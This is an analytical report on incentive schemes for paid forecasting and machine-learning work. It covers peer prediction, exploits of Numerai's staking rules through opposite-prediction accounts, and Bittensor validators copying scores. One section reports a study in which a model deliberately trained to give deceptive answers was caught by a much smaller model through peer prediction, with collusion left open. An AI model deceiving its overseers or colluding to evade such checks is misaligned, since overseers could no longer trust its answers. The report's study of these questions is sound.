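Real participants don't always find the most profitable strategy. Gao and colleagues cite three studies from 2011 to 2014 in which people reported truthfully under peer prediction. They also cite a 2014 study, which Gao led with another team, in which participants settled on uninformative answers. Shnayder and colleagues point out that one of the more encouraging studies offered many possible answers, which made it harder for participants to settle on the same one. Participants who shared a chatbot would not have that difficulty, so these early results are weak evidence about how paid workers would behave now.

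Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown had more success with audits in a large university class. Students marked one another's work, teaching assistants checked some of the marks, and unchecked marking earned a fixed reward. They report that the system worked well over three years. But a university knows who its students are and can lower their grades, a penalty that an online platform lacks.

### Peer prediction between language models

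The participants can also be models. In *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026), several models answer a question, and a separate, often much smaller, model tries to predict their answers. It estimates how probable model B's answer is, first without seeing model A's answer and then after reading it. Model A's score is

log P(B's answer | A's answer) − log P(B's answer)

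averaged over the other models. The idea is that an informed answer helps to predict other answers, including their mistakes, better than a misleading one does.

To test the method, the researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 50,000 deceptive answers. They then retrained it to prefer answers with high peer-prediction scores, using 120,000 pairs. The retraining recovered most of the accuracy the model had lost, although the predicting model had only 135 million parameters. It also worked better than retraining with scores from a 7-billion-parameter judge. In separate tests, judges did worse than guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction became more reliable as the size gap grew. Peer prediction took about 20 to 80 hours of processor time for the full set of 37,000 questions, compared with 10 to 30 for a judge.

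These results are promising for detecting a model that has learned to deceive, but the proofs cover only one participant deceiving alone. Qiu and colleagues say collusion needs more research. Participants who run copies of the same model could also produce similar wrong answers without coordinating. The same risk applies to a proposal to use peer prediction on Bittensor, a network that pays crypto tokens for machine learning work.

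## Numerai: making forecasters stake money on their own models

Stock forecasts don't need peer prediction because they can eventually be checked against the market. Numerai, a hedge fund in San Francisco, built a tournament around this. It gives outside data scientists historical stock-market data, disguised so that they can't tell which companies or measurements the numbers refer to. They train models on the data and submit predictions for the current market. Numerai combines these predictions into what it calls the Meta Model, which it uses to trade.

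Numerai scores models on live results, and participants can't look up next month's share prices, so they can't win with stolen answers, as happened in the PetFinder contest. They can still win by luck, though, and Numerai's first payment rules rewarded luck generously.

### Prizes with nothing to lose

Numerai at first paid participants in bitcoin for how well they predicted held-back historical data, which encouraged them to overfit to the leaderboard. It changed the prizes in 2017, when it had 12,000 participants, and wrote that it cared much more about live performance.

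Participants also had nothing to lose. In the forum thread *How was the tournament at the beginning of numerai?*, a participant who joined in August 2016 recalls people uploading thousands of random predictions. The rules allowed one account per person, but many ignored this, and finding and removing groups of connected accounts took a lot of time. If a random entry had a 1 in 500 chance of winning $100, a single entry would win 20 cents on average, but a script that submitted 1,000 of them would win $200.

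Numerai abolished the held-back data and the leaderboard, which removed the scores participants had been overfitting to. According to *Numerai’s New Tournament to Crowdsource the Future of the Stock Market*, it gave participants all the past data and paid them only for predicting the next four weeks. But some random entries will do well in any four weeks, so Numerai also wanted participants to lose money on bad predictions.

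### The 2017 staking auction

Craib, Bradway and colleagues (2017), in *Numeraire*, proposed a crypto token, abbreviated NMR, that participants could stake on their own predictions. A bid consists of a stake, *s*, and a confidence, *c*, which is the number of NMR the participant will risk to win one dollar. The auction works like this once the live results are in:

1. Numerai ranks the bids from the highest confidence to the lowest and works down the list.
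2. If a model's log-loss is below 0.693, the score for answering 50% every time, the participant gets the stake back and wins *s*/*c* dollars.
3. If the model does no better than that, Numerai destroys, or "burns", the stake. Nobody else receives it.
4. Once the prize money runs out, everybody further down gets their stake back and wins nothing.

The white paper gives an example with $3,000 in prizes:

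| Participant | Confidence | Stake (NMR) | Below 0.693? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WSW | 5 | 10,000 | No | Loses the stake |
| Xirax | 4 | 2,000 | Yes | Wins $500 |
| Phil Culliton | 1.5 | 3,000 | Yes | Wins $2,000 |
| Daenris | 1 | 5,000 | No | Loses the stake |
| Abriosi | 0.5 | 300 | Yes | Wins the last $500 (the bid was for $600) |

Suppose a dollar buys *e* NMR and a participant thinks her model has a probability *p* of success. Her expected profit in dollars is

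p × s/c − (1 − p) × s/e

which is positive only if *p* is greater than c/(c + e). If one NMR costs 50 cents, *e* is 2, and a bid with a confidence of 3 risks $1.50 to win $1. She should make it only if she believes her model will succeed more than 60% of the time. Craib and colleagues conclude that bids will reveal what participants privately believe about their models, and that somebody who knows her model is overfitted won't stake on it.

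### Two accounts with opposite predictions

That conclusion assumes one account per participant. Suppose a correct stake gains *w* and a wrong one loses *l*. A single stake is profitable on average if the chance of success is above l/(w + l). When *w* is larger than *l*, this threshold is below 50%, so even a coin flip is profitable on average. A participant with two accounts can also remove the risk by submitting opposite predictions. One account gains *w*, the other loses *l*, and together they make w − l whatever the market does.

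When confidence was low, a participant could profit from the auction without forecasting by using two accounts. Suppose one account predicts 0.501 or 0.499 for every stock and the other predicts the reverse. The first account succeeds if it is on the right side for just over 50.05% of the stocks, and the second succeeds if the first is right on fewer than 49.95%, so one of them nearly always succeeds. If both copy Abriosi's bid and NMR costs 50 cents, the successful account wins $600 and the other loses tokens worth $150, for a profit of $450.

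Competition could stop this. If other bidders use up the prize money first, both accounts get their stakes back and nothing more. At a confidence of 2, the gain equals the loss, so the trick earns nothing. The auction therefore excluded people with no belief in their models only if enough others bid above 2, which the white paper doesn't guarantee.

### Madmin, Madmax and The_Guy

By late 2019 Numerai had replaced the auction with symmetric payments and burns, so equal stakes on opposite predictions cancelled out. But it also paid a bonus to models near the top of a leaderboard, with no matching penalty for those at the bottom. Numerai's *Leaderboard Bonus Exploit Uncovered* describes how a participant exploited this asymmetry.

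An account called Madmin had led the staked leaderboard for about two months with a crude model that combined a few variables and took large risks. The investigator, already suspicious, checked a low-ranked account called Madmax. Its scores were nearly, but not exactly, the opposite of Madmin's. A third account, The_Guy, made up the difference, so the three accounts' scores added up to zero in every round. All three had staked 40 NMR on the same day in October 2019. Running three very different risky models gave the participant a better chance of getting one near the top than running two.

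In less than six months, the combined stake grew 85%, from 120 NMR to 222. Madmin held 167 of this, The_Guy 38 and Madmax 17. Numerai first decided to cancel the profits and ban all three accounts, but then let the participant keep everything and continue playing. It only excluded the accounts from the bonus for its remaining 100 days.

One reason was that the stakes were no longer equal. If Madmin had lost 10% in the next round while the other two gained 5% each, the group would have lost about 14 NMR. By then the participant was partly betting on Madmin, and some of the profit came from letting a winning stake grow, so the 85% overstates what the bonus alone was worth. Numerai also argued that participants shouldn't have to guess which strategies it would punish, and that it was Numerai's job to design payouts nobody could exploit.

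Ending the bonus removed the asymmetry, but honest participants also lost what Numerai called the most profitable part of the tournament. In *Numerai tournament changes over MMC ranking and leaderboard bonus elimination*, chimmlau (2020) advised beginners to join for fun and doubted that most data scientists would earn anything after the change.

### Paying for what the group doesn't already know

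A fund gains little from a hundred copies of the same good model. In 2020 Numerai therefore developed a score called Meta Model Contribution, or MMC. Numerai's *Meta Model Contribution (MMC)* explains the calculation. Numerai puts a participant's predictions and the combined model on the same scale, removes the part of the predictions that the combined model accounts for, and measures how well the remainder tracks the market. In simplified form,

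contribution = r(participant, market) − r(participant, combined) × r(combined, market)

where *r* is a correlation. Suppose the combined model has a correlation of 0.03 with the market, a small number but one that could be useful across thousands of stocks:

| Predictions | Correlation with market | Correlation with combined model | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy of the combined model | 0.030 | 1.00 | 0 |
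| Weak but unusual | 0.015 | 0.10 | 0.012 |
| Better but familiar | 0.020 | 0.80 | −0.004 |

Numerai's *MMC(2)* points out that copying the combined model earns nothing. But a participant whose predictions are right more often than not can still lose money because the group's predictions are better.

Numerai tried another measure, True Contribution, because some participants could earn a lot from risks that the fund's limits removed before it traded. Numerai's *True Contribution (TC)* describes how the company ran the combined predictions through its portfolio software, which applied hundreds of risk constraints, and estimated each participant's effect on the return. Participants couldn't reproduce these estimates, which depended on settings that changed from time to time.

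Participants could also choose not to stake on it. In 2023 many large stakers were making the fund's portfolio worse but were paid for simple correlation. Numerai's *Changing Scoring & Payouts Again To MMC Only* reports an average return on stakes of 30.65% over a year in which, by the company's account, the fund did poorly. The company proposed to pay only for MMC and hoped that fewer people would stake. One participant in the discussion of the proposal welcomed the end of optional measures, having found that they had barely changed the relative size of the ten largest stakes.

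Numerai kept some payment for correlation after all. In *MMC staking starts Jan 2, 2024*, participants cite a new formula of 0.5 times correlation plus 3 times MMC. Under this formula, before other adjustments, the unusual model in the table would earn 4.35% of its stake and the familiar one would lose 0.2%.

One participant objected that the combined model has to be rebuilt every round and that MMC pays nothing for this work. Numerai replied that a model with no MMC only repeats what Numerai already has. The objection is a good one, because if two people independently submit the same valuable model, each may appear to add almost nothing, even though the fund would do worse if both left. Paying for correlation compensates them, but it also pays people who copy a common method.

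### Limits on payouts

As stakes grew, Numerai had to limit what it paid out. Numerai's *Announcing new payouts system mini-release* set a threshold of 300,000 NMR for the main tournament, above which it would scale down both gains and burns. The multiplier was the threshold divided by the total at stake, so a total of 400,000 NMR would have cut gains and burns to 75%. Above the threshold, more staking by other people reduced a good forecaster's earnings, but it also reduced a bad forecaster's losses, which weakened the deterrent to bad forecasting.

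In January 2025 Numerai also sharply cut payouts in its cryptocurrency contest, with immediate effect, because participants were earning far more there than in its other tournaments (Numerai, 2025). A year later it raised the multipliers in its main tournament from 0.5 to 0.75 for correlation and from 2 to 2.25 for MMC (Numerai, 2026).

According to the community-run *Numeraire Tippening Dashboard* (2026), participants had about 1.27 million NMR at stake in February 2026, worth about $10 million at the time. This included stakes on a related prediction system. NMR then cost about $8, down from a peak of $168, so participants were also betting on the token's price. Someone who gains 30% in NMR while its price halves loses 35% in dollars.

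In August 2026 Numerai replaced the staking system for its main tournament. Under the old system, a single stake covered up to 24 overlapping rounds, and each round could cost 5% of it. The possible losses added up to 120% of the stake, according to Numerai's *What is Atomic Blockchain Staking?* Each round now has its own stake, and Numerai no longer scales results down when the total staked grows. But scoring takes 60 trading days instead of 20, so a participant's money is locked up for about 12 weeks.

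### Gains of 200% and losses of 100%

For rounds from 6 November 2026, Numerai's *Staking* rules multiply the correlation score by 8 and the MMC score by 32, using versions of both scores adjusted to remove common market patterns. The sum is the participant's return, with gains capped at 200% of the stake and losses at 100%. Before the change, gains were also capped at 100%.

This brings back a form of the old asymmetry. Opposite predictions produce opposite scores, so a participant who stakes 10 NMR on each side would get:

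| Return before the caps | First model | Second model | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | +5 NMR | −5 NMR | 0 |
| 120% | +12 NMR | −10 NMR | +2 NMR |
| 150% | +15 NMR | −10 NMR | +5 NMR |
| 250% | +20 NMR | −10 NMR | +10 NMR |

The pair never loses NMR and profits whenever the return goes beyond 100% in either direction. The participant could do this from one account, since Numerai lets an account stake on several models. The two sets of predictions would cancel out in the combined model, so the fund would pay for predictions that add nothing to it.

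Such returns may be too rare to make this worthwhile. An adjusted correlation of 0.04 and a contribution of 0.02 give a return of 96%, just under the point where the pair starts to profit, but anyone using this trick would choose models with unusually variable scores. The first rounds under the new caps won't have final scores until about the end of January 2027. Numerai could remove the sure profit by capping gains and losses equally again, but honest participants would then lose the higher rewards for exceptional forecasts.

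Another new rule, scheduled for rounds from 14 November, reduces gains without reducing losses. It applies to models whose adjusted predictions change a lot between submissions, probably because following them would require more trading. According to Numerai's *Staking* page for Signals, a sister contest in which participants bring their own data, a model keeps all its gains if its average change is 0.1 or less, about 54% at 0.2, and under 4% at 0.5. A model with no history keeps almost none of them, which discourages people from repeatedly staking on new, disposable models.

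The pair making opposite predictions can avoid the penalty by building up a history of steady predictions before staking, but an honest participant who changes her model substantially may still incur it. If her gains and losses would otherwise be equal, an average change of 0.2 raises the chance of success she needs to break even from 50% to 65%.

### Luck, live records and trust

Numerai participants can run many models without staking and later stake on the ones that did best. A stake pays only for later rounds, so a participant who mistakes luck for skill mostly harms herself. On Chatbot Arena, by contrast, a developer who tested many models could publish the best score even if it came from luck. According to Numerai's *Scoring* page, participants cannot erase a model's record, though they can abandon a bad model and start another.

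A model that suits only the current market can still do well in live results. In Numerai's *OHwA S01E02*, a speaker known as Arbitrage describes participants who tuned models to particular historical periods and used several accounts to find out which period the present resembled. He expects these models to do well briefly, then end up near the bottom if their owners leave them unchanged.

Outsiders can't easily tell how much staking has improved the fund's forecasts. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Crowdsourced quant backed by Paul Tudor Jones rides the crypto wave* (2021) said it was too early to know whether the approach worked. Hedgeweek's *Numerai AUM surges towards $1bn as AI hedge fund prepares soft-close* reports that the fund now manages more than $900 million, up from about $540 million a year earlier. Investors have evidently become more confident, but a fund's assets grow through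 new deposits as well as investment returns.

Participants also have to trust Numerai's scoring. In October 2020 chimmlau (2020) noted that staff were staking on their own models, including one with a stake of 1,486 NMR. Adding 0.01 to that model's score would have earned its owner almost 15 NMR, then worth about $460. chimmlau offered no evidence that anybody had done this, and found the staff very positive to deal with, but had no way to check. Numerai at least doesn't collect the stakes that participants lose, because it burns them. Anyone can confirm on the public blockchain that a stake was destroyed, but not that the score was right.

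## Bittensor validators: copied scores and concentrated stake

Bittensor is a crypto network that pays for machine learning and other computing work. Unlike Numerai, which scores its own tournament, Bittensor leaves the scoring to its participants. Miners do the work, validators score it, and the network pays both. It usually has no answer key or market price to check the validators' scores against, so it pays validators largely for agreeing with one another, which they can do most easily by copying each other's scores.

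### Subnets and the split of rewards

Bittensor consists of separate markets called subnets. FalconX's *State of Bittensor* counts 128 of them. Each subnet's owner decides what miners should supply, such as storage space or answers from a language model, and how validators should score it.

The network's main token, TAO, has a maximum supply of 21 million. According to Bittensor's *Emissions*, the network creates 0.5 TAO every 12 seconds, or about 3,600 a day. At $300 each, roughly the price in early April 2026, that is just over $1 million a day. Since February 2025, each subnet has also had its own token, known as alpha. The new TAO goes into pools where people can exchange TAO for alpha, and each subnet's participants receive newly created alpha. By default, 18% of the new alpha goes to the subnet's owner, 41% to miners, and 41% to validators and the people who stake tokens with them.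 Owners can change the split within limits, but miners must get at least 33%.

A validator's scores count in proportion to its stake. Token holders who don't want to run a validator can delegate their tokens to one. The validator gains voting weight and keeps a commission (18% by default in 2024), and the delegators get the rest of what their tokens earn. Delegators can move their stake to a validator that offers a better return, so validators compete on earnings per token.

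### Yuma Consensus step by step

A storage network can use cryptographic proofs to check that a participant has kept a file, but no such proof can show that one chatbot's answer is better than another's. Bittensor instead combines the validators' opinions using a procedure called Yuma Consensus, by default every 72 minutes. Bittensor's *Yuma Consensus* sets out the steps:

1. Each validator divides a total score of 1 among the miners.
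2. The network finds a consensus score for each miner, which is a median weighted by stake. It is the highest score with at least half the stake behind it, counting every validator who gave the miner that score or a higher one.
3. The network cuts any score above the consensus down to the consensus. This is clipping. Lower scores stay as they are.
4. It multiplies each clipped score by the validator's stake and adds up the results for each miner. Miners share their part of the rewards in proportion to these totals.
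5. It gives each validator a bond with each miner, equal to the validator's share of that miner's total. Bonds change gradually, typically moving a tenth of the way to their new value each time.
6. It multiplies each bond by that miner's share of the rewards and adds up the results. The sum is the validator's dividend.

The network also adds up each validator's clipped scores. This sum, called validator trust, is 1 if clipping removed nothing.

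Suppose validators A, B and C hold 40%, 35% and 25% of the stake, and each scores two miners. C gives miner 1 a score of 0.90, but C has only 25% of the stake. A gives miner 1 a score of 0.60, and A and C together have 65%, so the consensus is 0.60. For miner 2, B's score is 0.50, but B has only 35% of the stake. A's score is 0.40, and A and B together have 75%, so the consensus is 0.40.

| Validator | Stake | Scores for miners 1 and 2 | After clipping | Validator trust | Share of dividends | Dividends relative to stake |
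|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 0.60, 0.40 | 0.60, 0.40 | 1.0 | 44.9% | +12% |
| B | 35% | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.50, 0.40 | 0.9 | 35.4% | +1% |
| C | 25% | 0.90, 0.10 | 0.60, 0.10 | 0.7 | 19.7% | −21% |

Weighted by stake, the clipped scores add up to 0.565 for miner 1 and 0.325 for miner 2, so miner 1 gets 63% of the miners' rewards. Validator A contributed 0.24 of miner 1's total and 0.16 of miner 2's, which gives it bonds of 42% and 49%. Its dividend is therefore 0.42 × 0.63 + 0.49 × 0.37, or about 45%.

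With the default settings, and once the bonds have settled, the last two steps reduce to a simple rule:

validator's share of dividends = (stake × trust) / (sum of stake × trust over all validators)

A validator's return per token therefore depends on its trust, which measures agreement with the consensus and not accuracy.

Perhaps C is overrating miner 1 because they are friends. Clipping costs C about a fifth of its dividends but hardly helps miner 2. It lowers miner 1's share of the rewards only from 64% to 63%, because C's low score for miner 2 counts with or without clipping. Clipping works much better when the friend does nothing useful. If A and B both gave such a miner zero, the consensus would be zero and C's score for it would have no effect.

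A larger dishonest group can do more damage. In Bittensor's own simulations, where validators' scores varied widely and honest validators held 60% of the stake, the honest side kept its share only if it did about 73% of the useful work. By the same calculation, a dishonest group with 40% of the stake could gain a majority over time while doing only 30% of the useful work.

### Why copying pays

Anybody can read the validators' scores on the blockchain unless the subnet hides them. Suppose B stops evaluating miners and submits the consensus scores, 0.60 and 0.40. Its trust rises from 0.9 to 1, and its share of the dividends from 35.4% to 37.8%. B earns 7% more and no longer has to pay for evaluation. A can't raise its dividends this way because its scores already match the consensus, but it could also save the cost of evaluation.

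With more miners, a copier can out-earn every honest validator. Suppose three honest validators, each with 30% of the stake, score three miners 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2; 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3; and 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5. The consensus is 0.3 for each miner, and clipping leaves each honest validator with a trust of 0.8. A copier with the other 10% of the stake gives each miner a third. Clipping reduces each of these scores to 0.3, so the copier's trust is 0.9. It therefore earns 12.5% more per token than the honest validators. Each honest validator loses trust for scoring one miner higher than the others do, which the copier avoids by making no judgments of its own.

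Opentensor's *Weight Copying in Bittensor* (2024), a working paper from the foundation behind the network, gives the general argument. It holds the other validators' scores fixed and treats the miners' rewards as constant. If a validator with stake *S* gives a miner the score *w*, and the stake-weighted scores from everyone else add up to *R*, its new bond with the miner is

S × w / (S × w + R)

This grows with *w* until *w* reaches the consensus. Clipping removes any increase beyond that point. The validator therefore earns the most in that round by submitting the consensus for every miner, regardless of how it evaluates their work.

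Bittensor's *The Weight Copying Problem* confirms that many large copiers waited for other validators' scores to appear, then submitted the stake-weighted median. They earned more per token than any single honest validator. High returns attract delegators, whose tokens give the copier more influence over the miners' pay.

Some validators copy scores because they can't get miners to respond, not to avoid work. Taostats' *Weight Copying* explains that on some subnets, miners ignore requests from validators with little stake. A new validator can't evaluate miners who don't answer, and it can't attract stake without showing good returns. Copying lets it submit scores without evaluating miners and earn the returns it needs to attract stake.

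The copiers' agreement can also let a miner keep earning rewards after it stops working. Suppose B and C both submit the latest published consensus, and miner 1 then stops working. A notices and gives it zero. But B and C have 60% of the stake, so the consensus stays at 0.60 and 0.40, and miner 1 continues to receive 47% of the miners' rewards. A's trust falls to 0.4. Once the bonds have adjusted, A's share of the dividends drops from 40% to 21%, even though it was the only validator to report the failure.

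### Hiding scores until they are out of date

Punishing copiers would require identifying them, which is difficult. Opentensor gives the example of two validators whose scores pass through the same values at different times. Either can look like a copy of the other, depending on the delay. An honest validator with a slow connection can also appear to be copying.

The paper therefore proposes making copying less useful through commit-reveal:

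1. The validator combines its scores with a random number and publishes a hash of the two. A hash is a short code that doesn't reveal the scores but lets others check them later.
2. After the deadline for submitting hashes, the validator publishes the scores and the random number.
3. The network checks that they produce the same hash. If they don't, or if the validator publishes nothing, its previous scores stand.

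Without the random number, the same scores would always produce the same hash, and a copier could recognise one from an earlier round.

A copier now has only old scores to submit. In the two-miner example, suppose miner 1 improves and the consensus moves from 0.60 and 0.40 to 0.80 and 0.20. A copier that submits the old scores has a trust of 0.8, while an honest validator whose scores are each 0.10 away from the new consensus has 0.9. With two miners, trust is 1 minus the distance from the consensus, so the copier has lower trust than honest validators only if the consensus moves further during the delay than their scores usually are from it.

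Opentensor also proves that copying can be worse than honest work under commit-reveal, but the proof assumes a very favourable case. All honest validators see the same thing, and a coin flip decides the miners' quality in each round. Old scores therefore contain no information about new ones, whereas real miners are more predictable.

To see how much difference this makes, Opentensor ran a simulation with real scores and stakes from 30 subnets. It added an artificial validator that held 5% of the stake on each subnet and always submitted the latest consensus it could see. The researchers then increased the delay and compared the copier's dividends per token with those of the median validator:

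| Delay needed to bring the copier below the median | Subnets |
|---|---|
| 1.2 hours | 5 |
| 3.6 to 6 hours | 3 |
| 8.4 to 10.8 hours | 6 |
| 13.2 to 15.6 hours | 4 |
| 22.8 hours | 2 |
| No tested delay was long enough | 10 |

A copier that earns less than the median should lose its delegators, but it may still have no reason to stop, and Opentensor expected copiers to remain. If a copier shut down and delegated its own tokens to a typical validator, it would pay the 18% commission and keep 82% of the median return. The copier's return stayed above 82% of the median on all 30 subnets, and on five of them it was about 95% even after a long delay.

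The comparison leaves out honest validators' costs. A validator that earns $10,000 in dividends and spends $1,000 on evaluating miners keeps $9,000, while a copier that earns 95% as much keeps $9,500.

The copier did best on subnets where validators had low trust, meaning they often disagreed with the consensus. This fits the two-miner example, since the copier's advantage comes from avoiding those disagreements. But the simulation used only 13,680 blocks, less than two days of data, so it provides little evidence about subnets where the ranking changes over weeks.

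On most of the 20 subnets where the delay worked, waiting longer than six hours made little difference. Long delays also hurt new miners. Each miner is protected from removal for a limited period, and if that period ends before validators' scores take effect, the network may remove a good newcomer. Opentensor advises subnet owners to extend the protection by the length of the delay.

### Later versions of commit-reveal

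Taostats' *Commit Reveal 3.0* dates the third version to December 2024. In versions before the fourth, validators had to reveal their own scores, which created a new way to cheat, because a validator could wait for others to reveal theirs and then reveal its own only if this would raise its trust. Version 4 encrypts the scores so that nobody, including the validator, can read them before a set time. The key comes from Drand, an independent network that publishes random values on a schedule, and the blockchain then decrypts all the scores automatically.

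This closes the loophole, but according to Bittensor's *Commit Reveal*, the feature is off unless a subnet's owner turns it on, and the delay then defaults to one scoring period. That is about 72 minutes on a typical subnet, and it was long enough on only five of the 30 subnets in the simulation.

Encryption also doesn't stop validators from copying old scores. In August 2026 Bittensor's documentation still warned that if the miners' ranking hardly changes, old scores remain accurate enough to be profitable to copy and "nothing can prevent weight copying". It advises owners to design tasks that force miners to keep improving. That suits a contest to build better models, but a customer buying storage or computing power may want the same reliable suppliers every week, and copying is easiest when the ranking is stable.

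Another remedy is to reward validators for identifying good miners before others do. In June 2025 Bittensor described a new version of its formula, Yuma Consensus 3. Under the previous version, bonds with a miner changed only when validators with at least half the stake were scoring it, so a small validator that discovered a good miner gained little. The new version lets that validator build up a bond before the others notice the miner. With an optional setting called Liquid Alpha, the speed at which each bond changes also depends on how far the validator is from the consensus. Copiers can't score a miner before others do, so the new version should favour honest evaluation, but the announcement includes no measurements of its effect on copying. Each subnet's owner has to switch the new version on.

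Opentensor suggested peer prediction instead of commit-reveal for tasks without a verifiable answer, such as generating images. Under peer prediction, validators could still earn money for matching scores if they all used the same automatic judge, just as workers can by pasting answers from the same chatbot.

### How concentrated the stake was

Clipping protects a subnet only while no dishonest group has half the stake. In the first example, A and C together have 65%. If both gave miner 1 a score of 1, miner 2 would get nothing, and B's trust would fall to 0.5 because it had scored both miners honestly.

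In *Bittensor Protocol*, Lui and Sun (2025) examined how many wallets it would take to form such a majority. They work at FLock.io, another decentralised AI company, so they have an interest in how Bittensor compares with its competitors. Their data cover 121,567 wallets on 64 subnets from March 2023 to 12 February 2025. On the median subnet, the richest 1% of wallets held 90% of the stake and received 24% of the rewards. On more than half of the subnets, fewer than 1% of wallets could form a majority. Larger and older subnets tended to be less concentrated.

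The 90% figure overstates how concentrated control was, because most of the wallets belonged to miners, whose stake isn't used to calculate their pay. Among validators alone, the top 1% still held 66% of the stake on the median subnet. A validator's voting weight can also include tokens from many delegators, who may leave if they dislike how it votes. But one person can own several wallets, so a majority may require fewer people than wallets.

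Lui and Sun also measured how strongly rewards correlated with stake and with performance. For validators, the correlation with stake was between 0.80 and 0.95 on most subnets, while the correlation with performance was about 0.50. For miners, the correlations were 0.50 to 0.80 for stake and 0.10 to 0.30 for performance. They conclude that the network rewarded wealth much more than quality.

This conclusion goes further than the data allow, because neither measure of performance captures quality. For validators, Lui and Sun used validator trust, on which a copier does extremely well. For miners, they used a separate figure, also called trust, the share of a miner's total score that remains after clipping. If every validator agrees that a miner is poor, it can have perfect trust and almost no income. Bittensor has since stopped calculating this figure. The correlation between miners' stake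 and rewards may also arise because miners who earn more can accumulate more tokens.

Lui and Sun suggest giving validators a larger share of rewards for high trust, partly to discourage copying. But this would probably increase copiers' advantage, which already comes from high trust.

One proposal to prevent majority control is to cap each wallet's counted stake at the 88th percentile, so that stake above the cap carries no extra votes. On the median subnet, this would raise the share of wallets needed for a majority from 1 or 2% to about 20%. A large holder could try to avoid the cap by splitting its tokens between wallets, which is a Sybil attack. To prevent this, the network would have to make extra validator accounts expensive or find out who owned them.

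### Letting token prices choose the subnets

Until February 2025, the 64 largest validators on a central "root" network voted on how to divide new TAO between subnets. The crypto writer tzedonn (2025) points out in *dTAO mechanism out of control?* that they could favour subnets they had invested in or earned money from. Dynamic TAO (dTAO), the change that introduced alpha tokens, replaced this vote with a market in which subnets whose tokens had a higher average price received more of the new TAO. Lui and Sun's data stop just before this change, so their figures don't describe the system that followed.

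The market also evaluates subnets, and it rewards whatever makes people buy their tokens. In theory, useful subnets earn money from customers and use it to buy their own tokens, which raises the price. But a token's price can also rise because buyers expect others to buy it.

Subnet 28 showed this within weeks. According to tzedonn, an anonymous user took it over just before the change, named it "TAO Accumulation Corporation" and turned it into a meme coin, a token that people buy mainly as a joke or a gamble. Its miners did no computing, and validators scored them by how many of the subnet's tokens they held. Buying tokens therefore earned miners more tokens. The purchases also raised the price and brought the subnet more TAO, which attracted more buyers. Subnet 28 became the seventh-largest subnet by market value.

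Owners set their own tasks, and the task here was holding tokens, so the scheme didn't need to fake work or copy scores. The Opentensor Foundation ended it by using its large stake to run its own scoring code, which encouraged holders to sell. The token lost 98% of its value within hours. The foundation could intervene because the old root network still controlled about 95% of the distribution during the changeover. tzedonn expected that share to fall to around 20% in about a year, after which the foundation might be unable to stop a similar scheme.

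Bittensor has changed the rule for dividing TAO twice since then. Bittensor's *Emission* explains that from November 2025 to June 2026, a subnet's share depended on how much TAO people were moving into it, minus what they were taking out. The network then went back to average prices, with several adjustments:

- The average responds very slowly to the price of a new subnet, to limit the gains from a burst of buying at launch.
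- A subnet that withholds part of its miners' rewards loses a similar proportion of its claim on new TAO.
- The network reduces the shares of low-priced subnets. By default, it uses the 32nd-highest share as a midpoint. A subnet at the midpoint keeps half its claim before the final division, one with twice that share keeps 89%, and one with half of it keeps only 11%.

These adjustments might not stop another subnet 28. The slow average does little against somebody who takes over an old subnet, and a scheme that pays its miners in full for holding tokens doesn't withhold anything. The third adjustment takes TAO from less popular subnets, so it would even help a meme coin that had reached seventh place. FalconX estimates that only about 20% of circulating TAO was staked to subnets, so most TAO was not being used to judge them. FalconX's author owns a business that benefits from interest in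 Bittensor, so he or she has little reason to understate participation.

### Covenant AI's exit

Covenant AI ran three subnets and was Bittensor's best-known developer. It had led the training of the language model Covenant-72B, using computing power from more than 70 independent contributors. On 9 April 2026 its founder, Sam Dare, announced that Covenant was leaving Bittensor. The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026) reports that Dare accused Jacob Steeves, Bittensor's co-founder, of controlling a network presented as decentralized. Dare said Steeves had stopped the flow of new tokens to Covenant's subnets, taken away the team's power to moderate its own channels, withdrawn support for its infrastructure, and timed token sales to put pressure on it.

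Steeves replied the next day. In The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026), he said he has no power to suspend payments to a subnet. He admitted selling some of Covenant's subnet tokens, but said the amount was under 1% of what he had invested in Dare's teams. He said he sold them because the subnets were not running and were burning nearly all of their miners' rewards. He also said he had temporarily stopped Dare from deleting posts because Dare was removing "genuine, honest criticism", but had later restored that ability. He said he didn't know what the complaint about infrastructure meant.

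The two accounts of the payments conflict less than they seem to. In April 2026 each subnet's share of new TAO depended on the flow of money in and out of it, so a large sale would reduce Covenant's income without anybody switching it off. Steeves acknowledged that his sales had this effect, and said any other holder's would too. The rule does apply to every holder, but few could sell as much, and other investors watch what a co-founder does. Whether he was punishing Covenant or leaving subnets that had stopped working depends on his motives and the subnets' condition, which the two sides dispute.

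Steeves did not answer Dare's broader charge about who controls the network. The crypto news outlet Unchained reports that a site called Tao Papers, citing whistleblowers, attributed 38 of 41 network upgrades between 2023 and 2026 to infrastructure that Steeves controlled. Bittensor's own documents support the charge in part. Its *Governance* states that upgrades require approval from a group that holds three Opentensor Foundation keys, and that token holders have no vote on them. Its *Governance Plan* describes a more decentralised system, but that system was not yet running in mid-2026. TAO Daily's *Recap of Bittensor’s Novelty Search* reports that Steeves, when announcing that he had stepped down as the foundation's chief executive, admitted that the network was not fully decentralised. None of this shows that he used his influence over upgrades against Covenant.

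Other token holders were angry with Dare. TAO fell from $338 to $285 within two hours of his announcement, and the token of Covenant's main subnet lost almost 63% in a day. The Defiant's *TAO Tanks 20% as Major Subnet Developer Accuses Bittensor Founder* quotes a community member who alleged that Dare had sold subnet tokens worth 37,000 TAO (more than $10 million) as he left. Nobody has independently verified this, and Dare had not responded publicly when the article appeared.

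The exit also showed that a subnet owner could leave and still collect 18% of the subnet's rewards, because nobody could take the owner's key away. TAO Daily's *Bittensor community presses Const on the conviction upgrade* describes Steeves's plan to let token holders take back subnets, starting with Covenant's three. Holders would lock up their tokens to build a score called conviction, which grows with how much they lock and for how long. Locking began in late May 2026, at first only as a signal of commitment.

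Under the rules Bittensor introduced that July, anyone can contest ownership of a subnet more than a year old once total conviction exceeds 10% of its outstanding tokens. The account with the most conviction becomes the owner. A holder who locks up 12% of the tokens indefinitely would take about 11 weeks to pass the threshold alone, which gives others time to respond. The rule protects investors from an owner who abandons the subnet, but a wealthy buyer could use it to take a subnet from an owner who is still working on it.

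## Gauntlet: paying strangers to train one model

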